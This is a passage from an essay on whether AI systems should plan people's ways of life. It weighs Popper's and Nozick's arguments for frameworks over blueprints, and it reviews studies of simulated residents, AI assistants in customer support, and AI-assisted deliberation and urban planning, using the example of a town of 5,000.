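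Caputo also proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. An update that in effect amended a rule would have to go through the same public process as any other amendment. Courts' deference to an agency would depend on whether it had properly audited its systems, and no longer just on its expertise. The requirement for updates would matter a good deal in the town, because a new version could quietly change how the system weighs family evenings against bus queues.

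He is most hopeful about routine decisions that apply settled criteria to many cases, such as who qualifies for a benefit. In scientific disputes, he thinks AI could make experts' judgment easier to audit but could not remove the uncertainty. He sees the greatest danger in conflicts over values, where a system might present a political choice as neutral. He calls this "values laundering" and thinks AI should only set out the trade-offs in such cases. The town's holidays would be one of them. He admits it is uncertain whether AI will develop in the right way, whether politics will allow these reforms, and whether agencies and courts could carry them out well.

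In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) agree that digital systems can help citizens understand and deal with their government. But they warn that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. They also argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however capable the system is, because accountability is part of what governing means. They call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

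The more basic problem is that residents may understand a government perfectly and still be unable to stop it. Ukrainian peasants knew, without a dossier, who had taken their grain. Caputo accepts this and calls scrutability a precondition for accountability. Accountability also requires courts, elections and a free press, so his proposal helps most where Scott's last two conditions, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist it, are already absent.

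Residents would also need an assistant independent of the planner. Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model, built by one of a few companies, and he favours regulation to prevent it. If one company supplied both the town's planner and the assistant that explains the plan, the nurse would have little way to check either.

### What each side must show

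People who blame the failures on power need cases that separate its effects from those of ignorance. On Acemoglu's account, Ukraine had a well-informed ruler whom nobody could stop. Indonesia was almost the reverse, with willing settlers and ill-informed officials, and its worst-matched villages could barely feed themselves. Ignorance can do serious harm without force, though on a much smaller scale than the famine in Ukraine. The most useful missing case is a planner that knew its residents well and that they could easily overrule. If such planners usually did well, we would have better grounds for blaming power.

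To extend the argument to AI, critics must also show that a particular use gives the planner more power over residents than it gives residents over the planner. This is hard to show for advice the nurse can ignore, and much easier for a system that controls her home and work. Kulveit and colleagues need evidence that established rights weaken once institutions stop needing the people who hold them. Norway is some evidence against this, but a democracy that came to depend on AI companies for most of its taxes would be a better test.

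People who hope scrutability will protect residents must show that residents who understand a decision can get it changed. A town could measure this by counting how many residents asked an independent assistant about the plan, how many then appealed, and how often the council changed its decision. If 400 people who knew the system's reasons appealed against their evening shifts, and the council refused them all without a good explanation, AI would have helped residents understand their government without giving them more control over it.

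## The case for designing rules and leaving ways of life to residents

A council that refuses 400 well-argued appeals needs reform, but it is also fair to ask why one plan decided how 400 people spent their evenings. Some critics conclude from the record of planned settlements that planners should not design how people live, however much they know and whoever oversees them. They want planners to build a *framework* of rules, infrastructure and rights within which people make and change their own ways of life. Tanzania's officials gave the countryside a *blueprint*, a plan that fixes in advance how residents will live. The same government's city plots, where families built their own houses, came much closer to a framework, and they did well.

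On this view, an AI system could plan a town's pipes and bus routes but should leave its holidays to the residents. The philosophers behind the idea disagree about why blueprints go wrong, and their reasons lead to different frameworks.

### One institution at a time

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, distinguished utopian from piecemeal social engineers in a 1940 lecture. *Karl Popper on rewrites*, a post by the software blogger leontrolski (2022), reprints the lecture as a warning to programmers who want to rewrite working code from scratch. The utopian engineer reasons that rational action needs an aim, so a society must settle on its ideal state before planning how to reach it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils people suffer now and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts.

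Popper preferred the piecemeal engineer for several reasons. People who are suffering can say so, and others can usually see that they are right, whereas hardly anyone can judge a design for a whole society. Rebuilding a society also disrupts many lives for years, so the rulers need great power and have to ignore many complaints. When they silence unreasonable objections, they silence reasonable ones too, and then they cannot find out whether the plan is working. The work also outlasts the people who began it, and if their successors want a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices may have led in the wrong direction.

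Popper pointed out that people constantly make small social experiments, such as opening a shop, in answer to the possible utopian objection that nobody will learn to plan societies without trying. He thought remaking an isolated village from top to bottom would teach much less, because life there would not be normal and everything would have changed at once. A company that offered the town of 5,000 as a pilot for AI planning would be running the kind of experiment he distrusted.

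The philosopher Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, accepts much of this but thinks Popper offered a false choice between mending single institutions and rebuilding everything. Some problems are linked, so that solving one makes another worse. Alexander compares societies to climbers in a mountain range, where height stands for how well a society works. A climber who only steps uphill will stop on the nearest peak, even if a much higher one lies across the valley. He therefore recommends planning solutions to linked problems together, much as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model did for the town's shifts, buses and school day. But he gives no rule for how large a set of problems can grow before planning it amounts to rebuilding everything.

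### Many communities

The American philosopher Robert Nozick is best known for arguing that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tried to reach the same conclusion without relying on his theory of rights.

Nozick began with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world by imagining it, and everyone in your world had the same power. You may not imagine inhabitants who are bound to love the place. Anyone who could imagine a better world would leave for it, so a world would last only if none of its inhabitants could imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick called such a world *stable*. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that stability defines utopia without taking a side on what a good life is, because the inhabitants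 judge by their own standards.

Nozick then argued that no single world could be stable for everyone. People want different things, and even those who value the same things, such as work and family, rank them differently. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he illustrated this diversity with a list of people that included Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell.

Real people cannot create worlds, but they can found, join and leave communities. The nearest thing to utopia would therefore be a framework that holds many communities, sometimes called a meta-utopia. Each community could be as strict as its members liked, as long as people joined freely and could leave. A commune could abolish private property, and a monastery could wake everyone at four in the morning.

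Nozick also compared two ways of finding a good society. A *design device* builds it from a description, as an architect builds a house. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and discards the bad ones, as people do when they try communities and leave the ones that disappoint them. A filter can find something good that nobody could have described beforehand. People also learn as they filter, because someone who has lived in a commune knows better what to look for next. To show how little designers know, Nozick imagined cavemen planning the best society for all time and asked, "Do none of the reasons that make you smile at this apply to us?"

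How far AI weakens this case depends on whether the case rests mainly on human ignorance or on differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* treats ignorance as central. Bader thinks the passage about filters is only a reply to people who believe in one best society, and that the main argument is that people differ. A system that learned fast enough could in principle solve the problem of ignorance. It could even act as a filter itself, generating 10,000 plans for the town and discarding all but one, though it would choose by its own score before anyone had lived under any of them. Better knowledge would not resolve differences between people, such as those over the choice of market day.

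Nozick and Popper also disagree about what a failed community teaches. If a village changes its work, meals and schooling all at once and then empties, it is hard to tell which change drove people out. Nozick's filter still works for the people who leave, since they only need to know that they were unhappy. Popper's method is better for anyone who wants to copy or repair the village and so needs to know why people were unhappy.

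In a 1978 essay, Nozick noted that about 6% of adult Israelis had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a communal settlement that shared property and work, although the rest could have tried to join one. He took this as a rough measure of how many people would choose socialism when they had a decent alternative. The measure is very rough because people's choices depend on where they grew up and what they would have to give up. The figure is better evidence that people differ, and that a blueprint that suited one group would have been wrong for the other.

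### Where the argument gives way

In Nozick's thought experiment, people can leave a community without difficulty, so those who stay must be content. Real people also stay because moving is expensive or because somebody prevents them from going. Bader therefore counts a community as utopian only if its members would stay even without these obstacles. The nurse in the town might remain for years because she cannot face finding her son another school, and an AI planner that measured success by how few people left would count her as satisfied. A later section discusses whether residents of an AI-run town could really leave.

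People may also stay because somebody has changed what they want. Bader points out that Nozick's definition depends only on people's current preferences, not on how they came to have them. A community could meet it by brainwashing its unhappy members, or even by killing them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016) gives a gentler example of a woman who wants to be a dancer because her mother, a failed dancer, spent years talking her out of everything else. The definition could require authentic preferences, but philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic.

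This gap matters for AI because an AI system could cause a *preference shift*, a change in what people want that comes from the system meant to serve them. For example, children whose parents work staggered shifts may grow up not missing weekday meals with both of them. Nozick's definition would count such a change in the town's favour. A filter works only if people can judge a community independently, so a framework for the AI age would need some protection against systems that shape the preferences of the people judging them.

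Bader also doubts that Nozick's argument leads to a minimal state. Nozick is right that any larger state will rule out some community that somebody might want, but this only limits how large the state can be, and a smaller state or none might do as well. A minimal state may also leave people stuck in places they want to leave, when a larger one could pay their moving costs or help new communities start. People who want a framework but don't share Nozick's dislike of government can easily accept this last point, since it lets them add schools and moving grants.

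A harder difficulty concerns the right to leave. Suppose the only teacher in a village of 200 wants to leave, and the village will collapse if she does. If the aim is for as many people as possible to live in the community they like best, forcing her to stay looks justified, because it makes one person unhappy and keeps 199 content. So the right to leave needs its own moral basis, which Nozick had hoped to do without in this part of the book. His theory of rights would supply one, but it would be weaker than the framework requires, because it would let a community enforce members' contracts to stay.

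### Conditions to secure first

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies similar thinking to a whole civilisation. He expects companies to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, and complains that few people have asked what should happen if they succeed. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who has not yet chosen a career.

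MacAskill rejects utopian planning because each generation has been confident about the perfect society and its descendants have found the result repellent. He sees more merit in Popper's piecemeal approach but thinks it is insufficient, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Popper's rule was to tackle the greatest and most urgent evils. That rule could favour the wrong problem, because a sick person's suffering is visible today, while preventing a catastrophe that may never happen is easy to postpone.

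He suggests securing some things that would help a society whatever it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- gains from trade
- very little risk of catastrophe

MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction well. Many futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. In public debate, better arguments should win over time. Decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and the arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional and has not yet described a viatopia in detail.

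Keeping futures open is in tension with making arrangements hard to overturn. A constitution handles a similar problem by protecting the way people make decisions and leaving the decisions open. This is reasonable if the protected procedures are fair to everyone, but a group that thinks them unfair would be bound by them indefinitely. Not everybody would want all the goods on the list, either. Members of a religious order that has vowed poverty do not want abundance, although they might still like to live in a society that could treat their illnesses.

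### Open and closed communities

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks how a world of many communities could last once AI is powerful. Ramsahoye suggests that Nozick's vision of such a world has become the nearest thing to a consensus about a good future among people who write about advanced AI, though this rests on the author's own reading of their work. Ramsahoye describes this world with two variables, which together give four outcomes. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community keeps its way of life going, by teaching it to children and newcomers. *Permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

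| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities last, and people can move and learn from one another | Meta-dystopian enclosure: distinct communities last, but their members cannot leave |
| **Weak cultures** | Mono-cultural takeover: one culture spreads and replaces the others | Cultural collapse: communities lose their character, and no outside influence can revive them |

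Nozick wanted only the first outcome, which may be hard to reach because the two variables affect each other. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the *symmetry problem*. A small community that fears AI-written propaganda might filter what its members read, but the filter would also block news of better places to live. Selective defences would avoid this by stopping manipulation while letting ordinary persuasion through, but Aggarwal says nobody knows whether they are possible.

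The paper measures neither variable, so its grid describes possible futures without showing which is likely. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, are a useful real case. By most estimates, more than four in five of their children choose as adults to join the church, so the culture is strong even though they are free to leave. But the Amish keep it strong partly by restricting schooling and screens, so their borders are much less open to ideas than to people.

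### Whether a framework can be neutral

Rules that treat everyone alike may still suit some lives much better than others. Registered family plots, for example, suit a household that wants its own house better than people who want to herd animals over shared land. Bader notes that Nozick's argument about utopia does not cover who should own what, yet property rules largely determine which communities have the resources to exist. Communities that are pleasant from the first week will also recruit more easily, without being better for it, than those whose rewards come after twenty years of discipline.

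Nozick expected a different complaint, from people he called *imperialists*, who want to force everyone to live as they do. A framework that forbids this seems to favour the tolerant. Bader replies that it forbids only the use of force against others. Imperialists may still found a community and run it by their own principles. They cannot control their neighbours, and no arrangement could give them that control and also satisfy the neighbours.

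This is a good answer to imperialists but does not help the herders. A defender can help them by changing the rules, for instance by reserving some land for common use, but must then admit that no framework is completely neutral. The view is still defensible, because a blueprint favours one way of life far more heavily than a framework does.

An AI system that runs a framework could also introduce bias in how it records what people want. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that AI can collect many people's preferences and still impose one way of understanding the world on all of them, which it calls *ontological flattening*. Suppose the system lists a Jewish family's sabbath as a preference for Saturdays off. It might then offer them Tuesdays off and a rent discount instead, which would be reasonable if the sabbath were only a preference but makes no sense for a religious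 duty. The paper's remedies include letting affected communities help define the criteria and keeping disagreements visible, which could at least allow the family to have the entry corrected.

### Children who never chose

A framework justifies strict communities on the grounds that their members chose them, but children born there did not. Nozick recognized this problem and thought that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even though their home community might think it vital that they not find out.

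The US Supreme Court faced this choice in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to end their children's schooling at about 14 because the parents believed high school would draw the children away from their faith. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the three children. If one of the others had wanted to be an engineer, the ruling would have protected the community's freedom by limiting that child's.

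AI could make the problem worse. Ramsahoye imagines closed states that shape their members' values so thoroughly that no one ever wants to leave. Such a community would look perfectly stable. A personal tutor that talked to a child every day from the age of four might do some of this shaping without any new brain technology.

Defenders can fairly reply that no child anywhere chooses a community, and that a child in a planned town has even less chance of a different life if every town follows the same blueprint. The framework could also require all children to learn about other communities and give them the means to leave at 18. That would protect children substantially, but a group that depends on sheltering its young could not keep its way of life. Most defenders would probably accept this, but they would then be judging what a good childhood includes, which the framework was supposed to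 leave to parents.

### Somebody has to enforce the rules

Nozick's central authority would mainly stop communities from invading one another. Ramsahoye's would be much stronger, a democratic world federation that protected movement between communities, contained expansionist cultures, and used non-violent means against regimes that trapped their members. The paper adds that if tools for spreading a culture outpaced the defences against them, the system would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. A body with that power would be dangerous in just the way critics of state power fear.

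An enforcer's record can be mixed, as colonial history shows. Ramsahoye mentions that the British East India Company banned the burning of widows in India, ending a terrible local practice. But the company was also a conqueror, and few Indians had any say in what else it changed.

One reply is that enforcing a few rules takes less power than running people's lives. To decide whether a commune is holding someone captive, a court has to know whether she asked to leave and who stopped her, but not what she eats or when she prays. This argument works well for rules against violence and confinement, but less well for a rule against manipulating children, because the enforcer would have to look inside homes and lessons to apply it.

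Another reply is to let people make the rules themselves. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) proposes that communities define the values of the AI systems they use, within non-negotiable rules approved through broad democratic processes. People would have more reason to obey these rules than a company's terms of service. But a majority can approve rules that heavily burden a minority, so the minority would still need courts and a way to have the rules reconsidered later.

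### The town as a framework

Under this view, the AI system in the town of 5,000 would plan what everyone has to share, such as plots, pipes, roads and the main bus routes. It would not assign flats or choose holidays. If the residents formed eight neighbourhoods of about 600 people, each would set its own quiet hours, market day and festivals, and could ask the system how a change would affect the buses. A group of families could take several plots together and live as a commune. A short charter would forbid neighbourhoods from holding people against their will or keeping children out of school, and a court independent of the system would apply it. The nurse would agree her shifts with the hospital and could swap them with a colleague.

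Some decisions would still have to cover everybody. If about 60 children are born in the town each year, six years of primary school would have about 360 pupils, enough for three small schools with different hours. Seven years of secondary school would have only about 420, roughly enough for one school. Every family with a teenager would live by the same school day, whatever its neighbourhood had decided. Alexander would advise choosing that school's hours together with the bus timetable and hospital shifts. Popper would want the town to try a change for a term and keep the old timetable ready in case it failed.

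*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation based on work with community groups in Montréal, suggests that a city can measure its performance against a standard where people can negotiate one. Where they continue to disagree, the city should record the disagreement, deliberate and offer a way to appeal, rather than ask an AI system for the optimal answer. The town could set a standard for how long a wheelchair user waits for a bus with a ramp, but it would hold a public meeting on whether the main square should be quiet on Sundays.

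Eight neighbourhoods sharing one hospital and one secondary school cannot offer nearly the variety Nozick had in mind. Most of the choice would have to come from other towns with different rules, and residents would need help with the cost of moving to them.

The framework could also become a blueprint without anyone deciding that it should, just as widely followed advice becomes a rule. Busy neighbourhood committees, for example, might all accept the calendar the system drafted for them. A neighbourhood would be more likely to keep its own calendar if it listed its festivals itself and asked the system only which dates clashed with the bus timetable.

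## Can AI learn what residents know?

If a neighbourhood lists its own festivals, the AI system does not need to know which ones matter. But there would be less reason to leave the list to the neighbourhood if the system could find this out itself. Several research groups have run experiments relevant to whether it could.

An AI system could know what residents know in three senses. In the town of 5,000, it might predict how the nurse would answer if the council asked whether she minded evening shifts. It might learn her skills, such as calming a frightened patient at night. Or it might understand what matters to her about her evenings, perhaps the half hour when she reads to her son. A system could do any one of these without the others. Tanzania's officials mainly lacked the farmers' know-how, while Brasília's planners did not see what mattered to people about street corners.

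### Predicting an answer

A *simulated resident* is a language model set up to answer or act as a particular real person would. If simulated residents were accurate enough, the town could test a new school timetable on 5,000 of them before any family had to live with it.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the US population. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The people and the models answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

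The models matched people's answers 69% of the time. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The division makes a reasonable allowance for human inconsistency, but it also makes crude methods look better than they are. A 2026 revision of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, shows the size of this effect.

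| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given a few demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer would therefore score 75% on the adjusted measure. Knowing a participant's age, race and politics hardly helped. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between that score and the participant's own consistency, which is a substantial gain.

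When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So a twenty-minute interview with each resident of the town would probably collect much of what this method can use. The models sometimes found an answer the person had given in passing and sometimes inferred one, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more.

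The simulations were less reliable as a picture of a whole population. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.26 among the participants. It was 0.38 among the simulated people, even when the simulations used the interviews and survey answers. A council that relied on them would overestimate how closely residents' views follow their politics. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments, by a median factor of about five. If the town's system tested a later school start on simulated families, it might greatly overestimate the effect on real ones.

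Participants also played games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the simulations predicted these choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and adding interviews did not help. This matters because a way of life depends partly on what people will do for one another. In a fishing village, nearly everyone might tell an interviewer that a crew should look after a drowned man's widow, but interviews have so far been a poor guide to how much each person would actually give her.

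### Questions that nobody has asked before

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated people on a much wider range of tasks. The team, based mostly at Columbia University, started with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. It gave each person's answers to a language model to create a simulated version of them, or *digital twin*. Then 1,784 of the original people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from whether they would share a misleading article to what they thought of hiring algorithms. Their twins answered the same questions.

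Accuracy here meant how close a twin's answer was to its person's, whereas Park and colleagues had counted exact matches. A score of 1 would mean that every twin gave the same answer as its person, and a score of 0 that every twin and its person answered at opposite ends of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, which on a seven-point scale is an average miss of about 1.5 points.

- Random answers scored 0.629, an average miss of about 2.2 points.
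- A model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, or about 1.6 points.
- A model that knew 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was statistically no different from the full twin.

More than 500 answers about a person therefore brought the model less than a tenth of a point closer. They helped more in telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20 with all the answers, 0.15 with demographic facts, and 0.08 with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that sees only their similar demographics might guess 3 for both. Their twins might say 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each guess is still one point off. A correlation of 0.20 is still only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

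The twins did no better at estimating average opinion. Their average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten randomly chosen people. On this evidence, a council that simulated all 5,000 residents would estimate average opinion about as accurately as if it had phoned ten of them at random. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

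Some of these errors are a particular problem for an AI planner. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they imitated, and found online tracking less intrusive. If the town asked simulated residents whether an AI system should plan their shifts, it would probably get too favourable an answer. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and less accurate on political questions and questions where one answer was more socially acceptable.

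An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a general reason why small groups may fare badly. A statistical model trained to do well on average loses some accuracy on rare cases in return for more on common ones, and may give no sign that a case is rare. But richer information can narrow the gaps. In the revision by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between people with different levels of education fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic facts to 2.7 with interviews and survey answers, which was no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

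The two studies conflict less than their results suggest. Park and colleagues mostly asked standard questions about attitudes, on subjects a long interview is likely to cover. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about unfamiliar situations. Language models may also have been trained on descriptions of well-known experiments. For example, the twins strongly preferred default options when Peng and colleagues repeated a famous experiment on defaults, but not in a new experiment on the same subject.

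Better models could improve on these results, though Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best results from the older GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues later repeated one of the Columbia checks with Claude Opus 5.5 and their own participants. When a simulation was given a person's interviews and survey answers, its answers matched that person's more often (73%) than they matched a generic simulation's (64%), whereas the Columbia twins' answers had been closer to the generic model's. But Park and colleagues still used familiar survey questions. A planner's most important questions are about arrangements that nobody in the town has lived under, so the Columbia study is the better guide to how a planner would do.

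*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills evaluate a government plan, Canada's national AI strategy. It notes that most earlier simulations modelled what people would do rather than how they would judge a particular policy. It also cites a study of vaccine hesitancy in which agents built from census data sometimes acted inconsistently with their assigned demographics.

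### Learning a skill

Farmers and nurses know how to do things that opinion surveys don't cover. Customer support is a convenient place to study whether AI can learn this kind of skill, because every conversation leaves a transcript. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and suggested replies to other agents as they worked.

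Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on skills the best agents already had. When the software broke down, agents were still more productive than before they had it, so some of them had learned things they could use without it.

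Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this result as evidence that AI can extract tacit know-how, but the wording of the study's abstract became more cautious over time. An early abstract of *Generative AI at Work* offered "suggestive evidence" that the assistant spread the "potentially tacit knowledge" of better workers. By November 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had replaced "potentially tacit knowledge" with "best practices", and the published abstract mentions neither.

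The change was sensible, because the experiment does not show whether the best agents could have explained what they did. Perhaps they asked customers for the error message before suggesting anything, and could have written this down if a manager had asked. To find out, a company could give some new agents the assistant and others a guide written by its best agents. If the assistant helped much more than the guide, it had probably learned something that the best agents could not put into words.

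Support work also suits this method unusually well. Nearly everything the agent does is in the text, the company soon knows whether the problem was solved, and thousands of customers have similar problems. The economists found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the data for the system to learn. A Tanzanian farmer who knew which corner of his field flooded used that knowledge in one place, saw one result a year, and left no written record. The support study is good evidence that AI can spread recorded skills, but weak evidence that it could have learned what he knew.

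A more recent experiment shows that even recorded skills can be hard to improve on. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some support agents at the Chinese company Alibaba an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could use, change or ignore the drafts. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back.

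Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant interrupted the best agents' routine. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and with the assistant the best agents spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. They may have had a skill that the assistant lacked, but the interruption is a simpler explanation. In the town, a system that advised an experienced ward sister might disturb a routine that worked well because of its timing. Her notes would show what she did for each patient, but a system that only read them could easily miss the order in which she went round the ward.

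Workers may also stop supplying the material AI learns from. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one support worker's correction can pass into a shared system. Suppose she replaces the assistant's reply with a hardship exception for a customer. The company logs the change, saves it as a good example, and uses it to train the next assistant. When she leaves, she keeps her judgment but loses her prompts and saved examples, while the company keeps a tool trained on her work. Once her correction is part of the model's weights, nobody can reliably find or remove it.

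Ekelhart and colleagues cite research showing that people hold back what they know when they expect an employer to use it against them. The nurse might gladly explain to a colleague how she calms patients, but she would have reason to keep quiet if the explanation helped the hospital manage with fewer nurses. How much an AI planner can learn from residents therefore depends on whether they expect to benefit, as well as on the quality of its microphones.

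### Finding out what matters

One way to learn what matters to people is to draft a statement of their views and ask them whether it is right. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought people could reach agreement through fair and open discussion.

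The system worked with small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system applied a voting rule to these predictions to choose the most promising drafts. The members then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

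Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also found the machine's statements clearer and less biased, and participants' views tended to move closer together. The successful statements took some account of minority opinions. The researchers got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population. But 56% is a modest preference, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, so a professional mediator might have done better.

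This 2024 result is still useful because the Habermas Machine used simulated judgments only to choose drafts, which real people could then reject. At Edge Esmeralda, by contrast, residents did not confirm how the program split their community fund. The machine's method fits the evidence on simulated people better, because a wrong prediction only leaves the group with a poor draft.

But a group can agree on a statement that leaves out what matters most to it, because the machine combines only the answers to questions somebody thought to ask. People asked about market days will talk about market days, and few of Brasília's future residents would have thought to mention street corners.

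*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models could help with this as well. It starts from Scott's account of legibility and calls for records that include what activities mean to people. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called a bare record of behaviour *thin description*, and one that explains what the behaviour means to the people involved *thick description*. In the Kula ring, for example, Trobriand islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the trade would make no sense without explaining the standing that these objects gave their holders.

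Until recently only people could write thick descriptions, and there were never enough anthropologists to describe a whole country. Kommers and colleagues think that language models could now do some of this work. A model would read some of what residents wrote or said, decide which themes mattered in that place, and look for them in the rest. Human experts would check a sample. The town's system might then record that widowers from one street have lunch together at the Wednesday market, which a count of stallholders would not show.

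The paper argues for an approach and reports no experiment, so it cannot show that this would work. It lists several reasons why it might fail:

- The same custom can mean different things to different people, and a good record has to keep these differences.
- Saying what a custom means is not the same as measuring how much it matters.
- Meanings change, partly because of the systems that record them.

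Kommers and colleagues also see a danger in success, since a government could use the same method to search for disloyal thoughts.

The proposed check is whether experts agree with the model's description, but the model may only have learned the experts' mistakes. A model that learned from the staff of the livestock project in Lesotho, for example, would probably have repeated their mistaken belief that tradition kept people from selling cattle. A better check would show residents the model's descriptions of several streets and ask them to pick out their own, then mark what was wrong or missing.

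### Drawing the plan

AI systems have also drawn plans for neighbourhoods. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model to lay out land use and roads. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes many attempts and learns from a score after each one. Layouts scored higher if they put services within easy reach, included green space and had good roads. The model's layouts scored higher than those of human experts in both invented and real communities. Designers who worked with the model also produced higher-scoring plans in much less time.

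The optimisation was impressive, but it did not test what the model knew about residents, because the researchers had written the scoring rule. Costa's superblocks might well have scored highly for services and green space, even though their residents missed the street corners.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, tried to include residents by simulating them with language models. One model played a planner and others played thousands of residents with different backgrounds. The planner drafted a land-use plan for two areas of Beijing, groups of residents discussed it while others listened, and the planner revised it. The final plans did better than human experts' plans on access to services and on green space, and better than the other methods on satisfaction and inclusion.

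But the satisfied residents were simulated, and their needs came from a language model. The result shows that one set of models can satisfy another, and Peng and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that real people in Beijing would agree with the simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues could have checked by asking a few hundred actual residents to compare the plans. Without such a check, simulated participation is mainly useful for improving a draft before a public meeting. A council that used it to replace the meeting would have no way of noticing the simulation's errors.

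### An experiment in real neighbourhoods

None of these experiments changed how a community lived and then asked its members how well the designer had understood them. An experiment that did both could settle much of the disagreement. It would need many communities, because a single town might do well or badly for reasons unrelated to its designer.

Suppose 60 neighbourhoods of about 600 people each, in several towns, have to choose new hours for shops, buses and a shared hall. A lottery divides them into three groups of 20. In the first group, an AI system interviews every resident for 20 minutes and writes the plan. In the second, professional planners write it using an ordinary survey. In the third, residents write their own plan with the same budget. All 60 plans run for a year.

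Before the year begins, the AI system predicts whether each resident in its group will want to keep the plan, and lists what people will miss about the old arrangements. Two neighbours of each resident make the same predictions, because the claim for local knowledge is that neighbours know things about one another that an outsider doesn't. Beating a guess based on age and income isn't enough to show that the system matches the neighbours.

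At the end of the year, interviewers who do not know which group they are visiting measure three things:

- **Prediction:** how often the system and the neighbours were right about who would want to keep the plan.
- **Know-how:** how many workarounds residents had to invent, like the shopkeepers in Brasília who moved their doors to the road.
- **What mattered:** how many of the losses that residents mention, before hearing any list, were missing from the system's list.

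The numbers would be large enough to show big differences only. If the share of residents who want to keep their plan typically varies by 15 percentage points between neighbourhoods, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 20 is about

1.96 × 15 × √(2/20) ≈ 9 points.

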